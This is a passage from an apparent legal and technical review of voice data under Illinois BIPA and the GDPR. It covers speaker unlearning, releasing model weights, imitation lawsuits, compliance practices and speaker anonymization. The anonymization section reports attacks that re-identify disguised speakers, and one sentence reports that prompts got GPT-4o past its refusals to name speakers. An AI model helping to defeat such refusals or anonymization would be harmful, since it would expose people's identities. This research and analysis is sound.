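The most thorough way to remove someone's data is to delete their recordings and retrain the model from scratch. The new weights cannot hold anything from the recordings left out, but the developer must find every one of them, and each later request could require another full training run. Retraining also does little to prevent imitation, since Kim and colleagues' retrained model could still clone all ten people.

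Researchers have therefore tried to stop models from imitating particular people, which they call speaker unlearning. Kim and colleagues' model speaks in a random voice when it receives only text. They used this behavior to train a copy to respond in a random voice whenever it received a clip of a blocked person, while continuing to train it normally on everyone else. A cruder method, reversing the training on the blocked people's recordings, damaged the whole model, raising its rate of wrong words in other people's voices from 2.1% to 6.1%.

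*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) describes a way to block a person's voice without changing the model's weights. While the model is speaking, software compares the model's hidden layers with an average computed from 30 other people and removes part of what is distinctive about the blocked person. The method needs only one recording of that person and works for people who were not in the training data. Lertpetchpun and colleagues do change the weights. They train part of a model to replace blocked voices with permitted ones and penalize it when the result stays too close to a blocked voice.

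The table shows how closely each model's output matched the speaker in the clip, before and after the change. The three teams used different tests, so scores are comparable only within a team's rows.

| Method | People blocked | Similarity for blocked people | Similarity for others | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without their recordings (Kim and colleagues) | 10 | 0.71 to 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.64 | 500,000 steps |
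| Random voices (Kim and colleagues) | 10 | 0.71 to 0.17 | 0.65 to 0.63 | 145,000 steps |
| Random voices, repeated on another model (Lee and colleagues) | 10 | 0.66 to 0.51 | 0.68 to 0.55 | 430 hours on two GPUs |
| Changes during generation (Lee and colleagues) | 10 | 0.66 to 0.48 | No change | None |
| Replacement with a penalty (Lertpetchpun and colleagues) | 1 | 0.88 to 0.48 | 0.87 to 0.87 | 60,000 steps |
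| Replacement with a penalty (Lertpetchpun and colleagues) | 100 | 0.88 to 0.72 | 0.87 to 0.78 | 60,000 steps |

The random-voice method appeared to work very well in its inventors' experiment, where blocked voices ended up about as different from the originals as two people's voices often are. It did much worse when Lee and colleagues applied it to another model. They had a competing method of their own, but they used the original code, so success on one model probably doesn't reliably predict success on another.

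Blocking many people at once is harder. With 100 blocked people, the method of Lertpetchpun and colleagues hardly separated them from everyone else, and the rate of wrong words in other people's voices rose from 2.9% to 3.7%. A large developer could receive many more than 100 requests. The team also found that people in the training data were harder to block than people outside it, which fits the idea that training leaves some trace of a voice. But the gap was small, and the two groups came from different parts of the dataset.

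A developer could instead filter requests, refusing to clone any voice that matches someone on a blocked list. The simple filter that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried was useless because it also replaced the voices of people who were not on the list. A filter with perfect speaker identification worked well, so better speaker-recognition software would probably help. But filters and changes made during generation protect people only while the developer controls the system, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without these protections.

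Another option is to limit what a model can learn about anyone. Differential privacy restricts how much each training example can change the weights and adds random noise to the changes. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned CosyVoice2 this way, the AUC of their tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.54. They warn that the method usually makes the generated speech worse. Stopping training early was much less effective.

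Blocked lists also create a legal problem, because a company has to keep speaker embeddings or recordings of the people who have opted out and compare them with the clips that users submit. A narrator may therefore have to give a developer her voiceprint even if she is opting out to stop it from holding one. In Illinois, the company would be wise to get a written release from each person on the list, and in the EU it would probably need their explicit consent. The submitted clips may also contain the voices of people who have not consented.

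## Releasing speech models and voice-cloning tools

After a developer publishes a speech model's weights, it cannot recall the copies other people hold. Release also makes two more BIPA rules relevant, one on profiting from voiceprints and one on disclosing them.

### The rules on profit and disclosure

Under Section 15(c) of the act (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/15*), a company that possesses a voiceprint may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it. Section 15(d) prohibits the company from disclosing or disseminating a voiceprint unless the speaker consents, the disclosure completes a financial transaction the speaker authorized, another law requires the disclosure, or a court has issued a valid warrant or subpoena for it.

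Section 15(c) has no exceptions. A speaker can agree to the collection and disclosure of her voiceprint but not to its sale. Anything "otherwise profit" covers is therefore illegal even if everyone involved has signed a release.

Both rules apply to any private company that possesses a voiceprint, however the company got it. If a model's weights contain voiceprints, a startup that downloads the weights and builds a product on them has the same duties as the original developer. The startup would also have obtained the voiceprints, so under section 15(b) it would need releases from speakers it doesn't know.

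### Thornley v. Clearview

The journalists argue that a company profits from voiceprints when it sells a product it built with them. Google answers that section 15(c) covers the sale or lease of the data itself, for example to data brokers. It relies mainly on *Thornley v. Clearview AI*, a 2021 Seventh Circuit decision.

Melissa Thornley and two others sued Clearview in an Illinois state court under section 15(c) alone, on behalf of people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. They limited the case this way to keep it out of federal court, which can hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury. Clearview wanted the case heard in federal court, but Judge Wood (2021) sent it back to the state court because the plaintiffs had alleged only a breach of "a general rule that prohibits the operation of a market in biometric identifiers". She compared section 15(c) to federal regulations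 that let people possess certain migratory birds but not sell them. Preventing companies from profiting from biometric data gives them less reason to collect it.

*Thornley* is weak support for Google. Nobody had asked the judges what counts as profit, and Wood expressly gave no opinion on whether the complaint was adequate under Illinois law. Google's reading also fits the facts poorly, because Clearview's customers received photographs rather than face scans, so a rule limited to sales of the scans might not cover even Clearview. Google has a more direct precedent in *Davis v. e.l.f. Cosmetics* (2024), in which a federal judge in Illinois dismissed a profit claim about software-related sales because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company used their data in a transaction with anyone else.

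A stronger argument for Google comes from the act itself. The act's findings mention finger-scan payments, and companies sell stores the equipment and software for them. If all income from a product that uses biometric identifiers counted as forbidden profit, that business would be illegal even with every shopper's written release. Legislators who wrote detailed consent rules for such businesses probably did not mean to ban them.

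The plaintiffs can reply that "otherwise profit" must add something to "sell, lease, trade". On a middle reading that gives the words some effect, a company profits from a voiceprint if customers pay to use a particular person's data, whether or not they receive a copy. This reading fits the federal ruling that let a profit claim against Clearview continue, and probably also the ruling in *Delgado* that improving a product is not enough. It would not cover a general speech model whose customers cannot select a particular person, such as Carol Marin.

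*Thornley* may matter more for where people can sue. Wood suggested that a plaintiff could show a concrete injury by alleging that the sale deprived her of the chance to profit from her own data, or spread it to more people. The journalists allege that the companies' products now compete with them for work. That allegation helps them stay in federal court, but it doesn't establish that selling a model amounts to selling a voiceprint.

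### Selling access to a transcription model

A customer of a transcription service learns nothing about the voices in the training data and cannot reproduce them. The developer profits from voiceprints only under the plaintiffs' broad reading of section 15(c), which would treat every subscription as such profit.

The service also does not disclose a voiceprint to its customers. Disclosure is more likely to happen out of public view, for instance if the developer computed speaker embeddings while sorting its data and sent them to a contractor. Outsiders could rarely learn of such a transfer before discovery in a lawsuit.

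### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is a public disclosure. In the NVIDIA complaint, Loevy & Loevy allege that the company disseminated the journalists' voiceprints by posting the weights of PersonaPlex, Canary and Parakeet on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Section 15(d) suits this claim better than section 15(c) because it applies even if the developer gives the model away. But publishing the weights discloses a voiceprint only if they contain one, and the evidence that they do is weak.

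The three models also differ in ways that the plaintiffs largely ignore. Canary and Parakeet are transcription models, so downloading them does not let anyone generate Marin's voice. PersonaPlex holds spoken conversations, but NVIDIA limited it to 18 ready-made voices, each supplied as an embedding, a limit the plaintiffs cite as a safeguard against cloning. Yet the embeddings are probably the part of the release that most resembles a set of voiceprints. If they came from real people, NVIDIA would be wise to have those people's written consent.

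NVIDIA's model cards, the documents that describe each model, support the plaintiffs less than the complaint suggests. According to the card for another model, Magpie TTS Flow, the model analyzes "a speaker's voice" to copy its pitch, timbre and speech rate, but that seems to mean a voice the user supplies. NVIDIA's terms for its open models forbid "unlawful biometric data collection", but this restricts what users do with a model and is not an admission about NVIDIA's training data. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument about Magpie's training, in which NVIDIA used speaker-verification software to help choose between outputs. If the software computed speaker embeddings from the plaintiffs' recordings, that would help their consent claim, but it would not show that NVIDIA published the embeddings with the weights.

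A model card can also help people find out whether a developer used their recordings. NVIDIA's card for a 2025 version of Parakeet lists the training datasets, which include collections of YouTube audio and of audiobooks read by volunteers. A broadcaster could search those collections for her programs, which she couldn't do if the developer kept its sources secret. The card also lists a Creative Commons license for the model, not either of the two NVIDIA licenses named in the complaint.

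In 2023, Meta released the weights of two speech models, MMS and SeamlessM4T, under licenses that forbid commercial use. These licenses may help Meta defend against a claim that it sold voiceprints, but section 15(d) has no exception for research or free distribution.

If a model's weights contain voiceprints, publishing the weights could be very expensive. The 2024 amendment allows only one recovery for repeated disclosures of the same voiceprint to the same recipient. A speaker could argue that 10,000 people who download a model are 10,000 recipients, which at $1,000 each comes to $10 million for one voice. A developer would answer that it disclosed the file once, to the public, and that judges can award less. In the NVIDIA case, the journalists ask for only one award per person for each duty the company violated.

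### Models that companies kept back

Several companies have decided not to release voice-cloning models to the public. Microsoft announced VALL-E, which needed three seconds of audio to copy a voice, in January 2023 but did not release it. Meta announced Voicebox that June but withheld the weights because of the risk of misuse. Voicebox can copy a voice from two seconds of audio, according to Loevy & Loevy. In 2024 Microsoft also withheld VALL-E 2, warning that people could use it to impersonate someone or fool a voice-identification system. OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which worked from a 15-second sample, in March 2024 but gave access only to a small group of partners, citing the risk of misuse, especially in an election year. NVIDIA withheld its audio model FUGATTO over concerns about impersonation and deepfakes, according to the complaint against it.

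These reasons concern people whom a user might impersonate, not people in the training data. The journalists' lawyers use the contrast to argue that the companies could protect voices when they wanted to. This is modest evidence of recklessness, because a company can worry that a model will imitate anyone from a short clip without believing that the model contains anyone's voiceprint. The Meta complaint also cites the license for Llama, Meta's language model, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. That requirement restricts Meta's largest competitors and has little to do with protecting speakers.

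The lawyers argue that NVIDIA made an unlawful disclosure by publishing its models, and that Meta's secrecy shows it guards its models more carefully than the voiceprints inside them. If the weights contain voiceprints, both arguments can be right. A developer could then comply only by getting consent before training, because neither releasing the model nor withholding it would fix the problem.

Withholding these models has not kept voice cloning from the public. The Qwen team has since published the weights of a model that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Microsoft published the speech synthesis model VibeVoice in August 2025. It removed the code in September after finding that people had used it in ways the company had not intended, but other people already had copies.

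### Publishing embedding models and datasets

A speaker-embedding model measures voices, and publishing one does not in itself disclose anyone's data. The exception is the layer used to identify the training speakers, which engineers usually remove after training. In many designs, this layer holds one list of numbers for each speaker, which works much like an average embedding of their voice. A developer who published the layer along with the speakers' names would be distributing thousands of usable voice profiles.

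Section 15(d) probably does not apply to a dataset that contains recordings labeled with the speakers' names but no voice measurements, since the Illinois authorities so far have not treated a plain recording as a voiceprint. This result is slightly artificial because anyone who downloads the dataset can compute embeddings from the recordings.

Publishing a dataset of named speaker embeddings is the clearest case of disclosure. Each embedding can be compared with a new recording, and its label identifies the speaker. The publisher would need every speaker's consent under section 15(d). Selling the dataset would violate section 15(c) even on Google's reading, whether or not the speakers consented.

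This could cause legal problems when research data is later used commercially. In a separate opinion in *Thornley*, Judge David Hamilton imagined a person who agrees to let nonprofit scientists use her biometric data but objects when someone sells it to a third party. He thought her injury would be comparable to those courts have long recognized, such as the use of a person's name or likeness for someone else's benefit.

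### Selling clones of a voice

A company whose cloning tool stores a profile of each user's voice can ask users for a written release, which addresses the consent requirement for collection. Section 15(c), which bars companies from profiting from a person's voiceprint, is a harder problem. If the profile is a voiceprint, and charging for a product that uses it counts as profiting from it, a company could not sell voice cloning in Illinois even to people who want clones of their own voices.

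The plaintiffs suing Meta point out that in September 2024 the company signed contracts with Judi Dench, John Cena and three other celebrities to use their voices, reportedly for millions of dollars each. They offer this as proof that Meta knows how to get consent. But if Meta made voiceprints of the celebrities to build a commercial product, the plaintiffs' own reading of section 15(c) would make the product illegal whatever they had signed.

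On the middle reading, the answer depends on what customers pay for. A narrator who pays to generate audiobooks in her own voice is using her own data. A company that charges strangers to have her clone read their scripts is closer to trading in her voiceprint, because those customers choose and pay for a particular person's profile. The company could argue that they are buying speech and never receive the profile, but Clearview's customers never received face scans either, and the profit claim against Clearview still survived a motion to dismiss.

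A law meant to protect the narrator could therefore stop her from renting out her voice. Judges could avoid this by deciding that a profile used only for imitation is not a voiceprint, but then BIPA would not require a release for making the profile either. Google's narrower reading of section 15(c) is more attractive because it avoids the problem while leaving the consent rule in place.

Sharing a generated audio clip probably doesn't disclose a voiceprint, because the clip is a recording. If the tool gives the speaker's voice profile itself to a customer who is not the speaker, the company should have the speaker's consent.

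According to Loevy & Loevy, Meta offers AI translation of Reels, its short videos, in a synthetic version of the speaker's voice, but not in Illinois or Texas. The plaintiffs call this an admission. The exclusion suggests that Meta saw a legal risk in copying its users' voices, though Texas has since exempted much of this activity. It is little evidence of what Meta thought about training on strangers' broadcasts.

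### Where the law on imitation begins

BIPA regulates the collection and handling of voiceprints, not imitation, so a human impressionist who copies Marin on the radio does not violate it. Other laws protect recognizable voices in a product's output, and several recent cases show how these laws differ from biometric law.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage alleged that the speech-synthesis company Lovo had cloned their voices from recordings they made for freelance jobs. A federal judge in New York dismissed their copyright claims over the synthetic speech. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* explains that a voice is too abstract for copyright to cover. The judge also rejected their federal trademark claims. In a passage that Google quotes, he wrote that trademark law protects voices only where they "function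 primarily as source identifiers rather than as products themselves". That test is difficult for narrators to meet because their voice is the product. But the judge allowed the actors' consumer-protection and contract claims to proceed, along with claims under New York's law on the commercial use of a person's voice.

David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, sued Google in a California state court in January 2026. He alleges that the male host in NotebookLM's AI-generated podcasts has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene's real complaint was that it had copied his recordings, which would make this a copyright matter. On July 23, Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed and sent the case back to state court (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, 2026). He held that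 Greene's claims concern the program's output, not its input. Copyright law can cover a particular performance fixed in a recording, but no recording contains the whole of a person's voice.

Breyer relied on *Midler v. Ford*, a 1988 case in which Ford had a license to a Bette Midler song and hired a singer to imitate her. He saw no reason to treat imitation by AI differently. But he added in a footnote that copyright law would override any part of Greene's claim that treated copying his programs as unfair competition in itself. Google could quote the footnote against the journalists, although they would reply that BIPA concerns measurement, not copying.

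Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* on October 29 that a California judge had overruled Google's demurrer, the state's version of a motion to dismiss. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the voice is Greene's. Google calls the allegations baseless, according to PC Gamer's *A radio host is suing Google for an AI-generated voice*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several listeners had named Greene, while others heard the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of a comedy podcast. This disagreement could hurt Greene's case, which depends on people recognizing him.

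Greene alleges that Google trained on his programs, but he does not have to prove it. He also alleges that the voice is unlawfully similar "regardless of the precise technical means used". For their biometric claims, the journalists must show that Google took their voiceprints, but they could win even if no product sounds like them. A little-known guest on a single podcast would have almost no chance with a claim like Greene's, although a developer might have measured her voice just as it measured his.

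The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0836* amended the state's Right of Publicity Act to address imitation. Entertainment Partners' *Illinois Is the Second State in the Nation to Ban Unauthorized AI-Generated* (2025) quotes the definition of a digital replica as a "newly created, electronic representation" of an actual person's voice, image or likeness. The replica must also be fixed in a recording or similar work. Model weights are not a recording of anyone, so publishing a model does not in itself distribute a replica, even if the developer trained it on Marin's broadcasts. Someone who used the model to fake a report by Marin and posted the audio would face much greater legal risk.

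## How firms try to comply

The makers of voice-cloning tools usually deal with one speaker at a time, so they can ask for consent. A developer that downloads speech in bulk can rarely do that, so it has to rely more on recordings from paid or volunteer speakers, product restrictions, deletion, record-keeping and software that disguises voices.

### Recorded consent for cloned voices

Google's Chirp 3 service requires two short recordings. In one, the speaker claims to own the voice and adds, "I consent to Google using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". The other is up to ten seconds of speech that Google uses to copy the voice. According to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3:即時 Custom Voice*, a Chinese version of the instructions from January 2026, both recordings should be made in the same surroundings. In September 2025, customers still had to request access to the feature.

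To clone a voice with Microsoft's tools, a customer needs a recorded statement in which the speaker acknowledges that a named company will create and use the voice. For the professional version, the customer must also type in the names of the speaker and the company, and training can't start unless they match the recording. For the personal version, Microsoft also uses the statement to check that the same person is speaking in the training recordings.

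Loevy & Loevy argue that Google's procedure shows it knows what "BIPA-compliant consent looks like", but this gives Google too much credit. The consent sentence names the company and a purpose, but it does not mention a voiceprint or how long Google will keep one. The recording might serve as a signature, but the speaker would also have to see a written notice with the missing details. Showing the notice only to the business customer who holds the account would not be enough.

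Microsoft's check creates a further duty, because software has to measure both voices to compare them. The company would be wise to get a release covering the comparison before running it. The check is also vulnerable to an impostor who has already cloned someone's voice with a freely available model and could generate the consent statement in that voice.

### Hired and donated voices

A company that hires speakers can put a full release in the contract, along with the pay and the permitted uses. When Google launched its Custom Voice product in March 2022, Google Cloud promised to review each use to ensure that "adequate voice actor consent is given". In the last stage of training its dialogue model, Google DeepMind used unscripted conversations between voice actors, with precise labels showing who was speaking.

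A contract does not protect a company that later does something outside its terms, as the actors suing Lovo allege it did. Similarly, a license from an audiobook publisher does not cover the narrator's biometric data unless the narrator has signed a biometric release.

Some firms train on donated recordings. For Mozilla's Common Voice, volunteers read sentences aloud in more than 100 languages, and other volunteers check the recordings. Mozilla publishes the audio without copyright restrictions and asks people who download it not to try to identify the speakers. Meta used some of it to train its audio codec, EnCodec. Donors know that strangers will use their recordings to build speech technology, so a developer that uses them is in a much better position under the GDPR than one that copies a radio interview.

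Volunteers who donate recordings to Mozilla's Common Voice give up copyright, but that is not a release under BIPA. A volunteer who donated a recording in 2019 would not have received written notice from a developer that computed a speaker embedding from it in 2026. The developer could solve this by not computing speaker embeddings, or by using only datasets whose donors had signed a release covering later users. Donors may also change their minds, and Mozilla can't recall copies that developers have already downloaded. A model trained only on donated speech would probably transcribe conversation less well, because people reading prepared sentences don't sound much like people interrupting each other on a podcast.

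### The gap between hired voices and pretraining audio

The journalists suing Google point out that it recorded consent from the people whose voices it cloned but did not ask any of the people whose speech makes up its hundreds of thousands of hours of pretraining audio. They call this "a business decision". They also allege that Google offers speakers no way to have their recordings removed.

Google could explain why it treats voice cloning and pretraining differently without admitting that pretraining requires consent. A cloning tool lets a customer speak in a particular person's voice, which creates an obvious risk of impersonation, while pretraining does not depend on any particular person. Google also needed contracts with its voice actors simply to hire them. Its consent procedures therefore show that it had considered speakers' rights, but are only modest evidence that it thought the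 law required consent for pretraining.

A rough calculation suggests that developers could contact everyone recorded in some large speech datasets to ask for consent, but not in others. Suppose 300,000 hours of speech contain 150,000 people, and finding and contacting each one takes 20 minutes. The work would take 50,000 hours, or about a year for 25 employees, which Google could easily afford. At the same rate, Xiaomi's 100 million hours would need more than 8,000 employees for a year.

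Finding names and getting answers would be harder, because some speakers are anonymous callers or passers-by and many others would ignore the message. If people who account for a tenth of the audio agreed, the developer would have 30,000 hours left, half of what wav2vec 2.0 used in 2020. The reply is therefore a fairly convincing explanation of why consent can't support training at today's scale, but a less convincing reason for asking nobody, since podcast hosts and audiobook narrators are usually easy to find.

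BIPA has no exception for cases where consent is hard to get, and the judge in the ACLU's case against Clearview called a similar difficulty a problem of the company's own making. The argument that consent is impractical to get is more useful in Europe, where a developer can rely on legitimate interests if it passes the required tests. In Illinois, the argument mainly supports defining "voiceprint" narrowly, on the theory that legislators would not have written a consent rule nobody could follow.

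### Settings, missing features and blocked states

A company that wants to train on its users' audio can ask them to opt in, as Apple did when it resumed human review of Siri recordings, or train by default and let them opt out. An opt-in screen that gives proper notice can also serve as a written release, but an opt-out setting cannot, because a user who never opens the settings has not signed anything. Neither approach obtains consent from the other person on a call, and opting out later does not change a model that the company has already trained.

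Some companies leave out features that recognize people, or promise not to use them. Workflow Corporation, a small company that sells voice cloning to radio stations, says in its notice to users that it does no "voice identification, speaker matching or emotion analysis". The same notice describes the voice data it stores as "derived biometric data" because the data encodes the voice. The promise would help under Article 9 of the GDPR, but it would help less under the capability rule that judges have applied to BIPA.

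A company may also train its model to refuse to name speakers. This limits what customers can do, but it does not remove information from the model. Suitable instructions can also get around the refusals, as He and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

Blocking a feature in Illinois, as Meta allegedly did with its translated Reels, reduces the number of new claims. It also removes sales in the state that plaintiffs could cite to show that the company acted there. But location checks can miss Illinois residents who are traveling or use a billing address elsewhere. Blocking customers also doesn't remove Illinois speakers already in the training data. A developer could try to exclude those speakers, but podcasts seldom list each guest's location.

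### Deleting audio and keeping records

Deleting voice data quickly limits what a thief can steal and helps a company meet BIPA's destruction deadlines. But the company may still need consent, because a voice measurement may count as captured even if software deletes it immediately.

A company that deletes its source lists along with the audio may be unable to defend itself, because it cannot easily show that it never used a particular broadcast or that a speaker signed a release. For Yelovets, the practical question is whether a company can show how a voice "entered, moved through and left its systems". The article recommends classifying each form of voice data by whether it could identify a speaker, and recording who controlled it and where the work took place. The Illinois cases are likely to depend on those facts.

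A log that links each file to a web address lets a developer find a narrator's audiobooks when she asks for their removal, but it also links her voice to her name, which helps a plaintiff prove that the company could have identified her. Keeping the log in a separate system with few authorized users reduces that legal risk but does not eliminate it. Keeping no log is probably worse, because the developer then could not honor objections, check licenses or write the summaries of training data that California and the EU require of some developers.

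### How speaker anonymization works

Speaker anonymization alters a recording to make the speaker hard to recognize while keeping the words. In *Anonymizing Speech*, Champion (2023) compares it with encryption and with training on users' own devices. He considers those methods better at protecting privacy but notes that companies would have to rebuild their systems to use them. Anonymization produces ordinary audio, which companies can process with their existing software.

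Most systems work in three steps:

1. Software separates the recording into its content, usually the hidden-layer output of a speech-recognition model, its pitch, and a speaker embedding.
2. It replaces the embedding with that of a "pseudo-speaker", who may be a real person, an average of several people or an invention.
3. A speech synthesizer combines the original content and pitch with the new voice.

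*The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to choose the new voice. One system finds the 200 voices in a collection that are least like the speaker's, picks 100 of them at random and averages their embeddings. Another uses a neural network to generate an embedding and checks that it is far enough from the original. It also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each speech sound by a random number between 0.6 and 1.4, because a person's way of speaking can also identify them.

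The VoicePrivacy challenges are research competitions that have tested such systems since 2020. They measure privacy by the equal error rate of an attacker who compares anonymized recordings with samples from known speakers. Here a high rate is good, and 50% means that the attacker is guessing. They measure usefulness partly by the word error rate (WER) of a transcription model:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

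If the model gets two words wrong, misses one and adds one in a passage of 100 words, its rate is 4%.

The attacker in the 2024 challenge had the same anonymization software as the user. It anonymized its own samples of each speaker and trained a speaker-matching system on anonymized speech from 921 other people. The most private entry transcribed each recording with Whisper and had a synthesizer read the text. The attacker's error rate was 49.5%, and the word error rate rose only from 1.85% to 3.75%. But the method discards the speaker's tone. Software choosing among four emotions was right 71% of the time on the original speech and 31% afterwards, when guessing would give 25%.

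### Attacks on anonymized speech

Better attackers have since made many of these systems look weaker. In *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge*, Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2025) invited researchers to attack seven of them. The best attacks cut the equal error rate by 25% to 44%. The 2025 paper reported that the rate stayed above 25% for the best systems, while the 2026 paper concludes that it fell below 20% for four leading systems. The two figures conflict, but both are far from 50%. Among the seven, the Whisper method appeared only as half of a system that switched at random between it and a weaker method.

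Attackers can use more than the sound of a voice to identify an anonymized speaker. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) cites research that identified speakers after anonymization from the length of their speech sounds and the rhythm of their speech. Attackers can also study how voice-conversion software behaves. The paper reports that six teams competed in 2024 to tell whether two converted recordings came from the same original speaker.

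The organizers of the 2026 VoicePrivacy challenge trained their attacker on about 9,000 hours of converted speech from that contest. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues) reported that the attacker's equal error rate was 21.3% on the most private of the four English reference systems, down from 34% in 2024. *Listen to the Features* (Schneider, Zabkowski and colleagues, 2026) reported that the organizers later fixed a software fault and changed the list of comparisons, which lowered the rates by another 2.5 points on average.

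*LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) reports the most recent results, for a system that disguises speech with a half-second delay. The table compares this system with the reference system and two entries from 2024. The figures come from slightly different test runs, so small differences mean little.

| Speech | Word error rate | Equal error rate, 2024 attacker | Equal error rate, 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
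| Unaltered | 1.8% | About 5% | About 5% |
| Best English reference system | 4.7% | 34% | 18.6% |
| LiveAnon | 4.3% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| Random switching between two methods | 3.2% | 41.3% | Not reported |
| Whisper followed by a synthesizer | 3.8% | 49.5% | Not reported |

An equal error rate of 18% protects poorly against an attacker who already suspects who the speaker is, because the attacker would judge 82% of pairs of clips correctly. It protects better against a mass search. If an attacker compared one disguised clip with clips of 1,000 strangers at the equal-error threshold, about 180 of the strangers would match by mistake. Several clips of the same person would probably narrow the list.

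Reducing speech to text seems to help most. In the 2026 challenge's multilingual tests, one reference system kept each speaker's pitch, loudness and timing, and the attacker's error rate averaged 11.8%. Another discarded all three, and the rate rose to 40.5%. In English, however, it reached only 22.7%. The recordings were audiobooks, so the attacker may have learned something from the words, though the organizers do not explain the result. The method also damaged the speech badly, raising the average word error rate from 5.7% to 22%.

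*DP-VOXLET* (2026) instead adds random changes with a mathematically provable privacy guarantee. Its results were competitive with many of the 2024 entries, which offered no such guarantee, but it was tested against the 2024 style of attacker.

No equal error rate proves that speech is anonymous in the legal sense. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that this average can hide a few people who remain easy to recognize, and that it does not measure what European regulators ask about, such as whether someone can single out a person or link two records about them. The words may also name the speaker, even when the voice is disguised. A European developer should therefore treat disguised speech as safer, but still as personal data covered by the GDPR.

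Anonymization also has practical limits for training. Earlier research found that it can distort the words in noisy, spontaneous speech, whereas the challenges mostly test clean recordings of one person reading. A transcription model also needs training on many kinds of voices. If the software gave every speaker the same voice, as LiveAnon did in its tests, the model would probably transcribe real callers less accurately. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. At LiveAnon's reported speed, anonymizing a million hours of speech would take about 170,000 hours on one graphics card, or a week on 1,000 cards.

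### Measuring a voice in order to hide it

An anonymization system that searches for the voices least like a speaker's must first compute an embedding of the speaker's voice. Under BIPA's wording, this could count as collecting a voiceprint, since an embedding is the clearest candidate for one. The consent rule has no exception for good intentions or quick deletion.

It is safer to assume that this kind of anonymization needs a release in Illinois, which makes it nearly useless for strangers' podcasts. A developer could argue that the software computes the embedding only to get rid of it, and that the act exists to protect people from the misuse of such data. A judge might well be reluctant to penalize a company for protecting privacy. But the same argument would excuse any brief measurement with a harmless purpose, and judges who use the capability rule have not accepted purpose as a defense.

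A developer can avoid much of the problem by choosing a design that never computes an embedding of the original speaker. The Whisper method and LiveAnon both work this way. LiveAnon combines a speech-recognition model's hidden-layer output with three seconds of speech from a fixed volunteer. Schneider and colleagues go further and use no target voice. Their system produces robotic speech with a word error rate of 2.5%, but it reached only the challenge's lowest privacy category.

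These designs still take some measurements of the voice. A simple classifier given the hidden-layer output that LiveAnon uses picked the right speaker out of 40 for 29% of clips, compared with 2.5% for guessing. That output might count as a "voiceprint" under the broadest reading of the term, but would not under a reading that covers only data ready for comparison. Testing whether the disguise works also requires speaker embeddings, so a developer should run its tests on people who have signed a release.

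### A worked example

Suppose a company in Ohio wants to train a transcription model that will not label speakers or generate speech. It has 200,000 hours of podcasts, 20,000 hours of its users' calls and 5,000 hours of speech licensed from a supplier. It sells to customers in Illinois, Texas and Germany.

A company first records where each file came from, when and under what terms it obtained the file, which measurements its software will compute from it, and when it will delete the file. It then sets different rules for each source.

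| Source | Permission | Measurements | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed speech | Signed release from each speaker | Any that the release covers | On the date in the release |
| User calls | Separate opt-in from each person on the call | Only those needed for transcription | After 12 months, or sooner if someone withdraws |
| Podcasts | None from most speakers | Only those needed for transcription | After final tests of the model |

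The company asks the supplier of its licensed speech for the speakers' releases as well as a copyright license. It checks that the releases name the company, cover training and state a time period. It drops any recording that has no release.

For the calls, the company asks users to consent to training on a screen separate from its terms of service. In the notice, it states that the recordings may contain what Illinois law calls a voiceprint, without conceding that they do. It gives the purpose as training this model and its successors for 12 months, so that the purpose does not end with the first model. The company sends the other person on the call a link to the same notice. If only one person agrees, it keeps only that person's side, provided the phone system recorded the two sides separately. It discards the rest. The same opt-in can serve as consent in Germany, but the company should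 also check the wiretapping laws that apply to recording the call.

The podcasts are the hardest part. Training a transcription model does not require identifying the speakers, so the company cuts the audio at pauses instead of splitting it by speaker, which avoids creating speaker embeddings. It skips websites that forbid scraping and programs made for children, publishes a list of the shows it plans to use, and waits two months for objections. Anyone can then ask it to remove an episode by title, without a voice search. The company also documents why it can rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR, but no filter will fully solve the problem of guests who talk about their health or religion.

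The firm decides against anonymizing the podcasts because that would remove the variety of voices the model needs. But it does disguise the voices in clips it sends to outside reviewers, using a method without speaker embeddings. It also keeps customer accounts separate from the podcast files so that employees cannot easily use the accounts to identify voices in the podcasts.

Once the model is ready, the company publishes a summary of the training data and a retention policy, and forbids customers from using the model to recognize people. Texas law probably exempts the training. If the company later wants to label speakers by name, it should build that feature separately and get new releases.

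Illinois remains the largest risk. If the podcasts include 100,000 US residents, distributed like the general population, about 3,700 of them live in Illinois. If a court decided that ordinary transcription features are voiceprints and that the state's law applies to training in Ohio, one award per person for collection without consent would total $3.7 million if the company was negligent, or $18.5 million if it was reckless. The company could reduce that figure by asking hosts in Chicago to sign releases and dropping the shows of those who refuse, but it would still miss guests who called in from elsewhere in Illinois.
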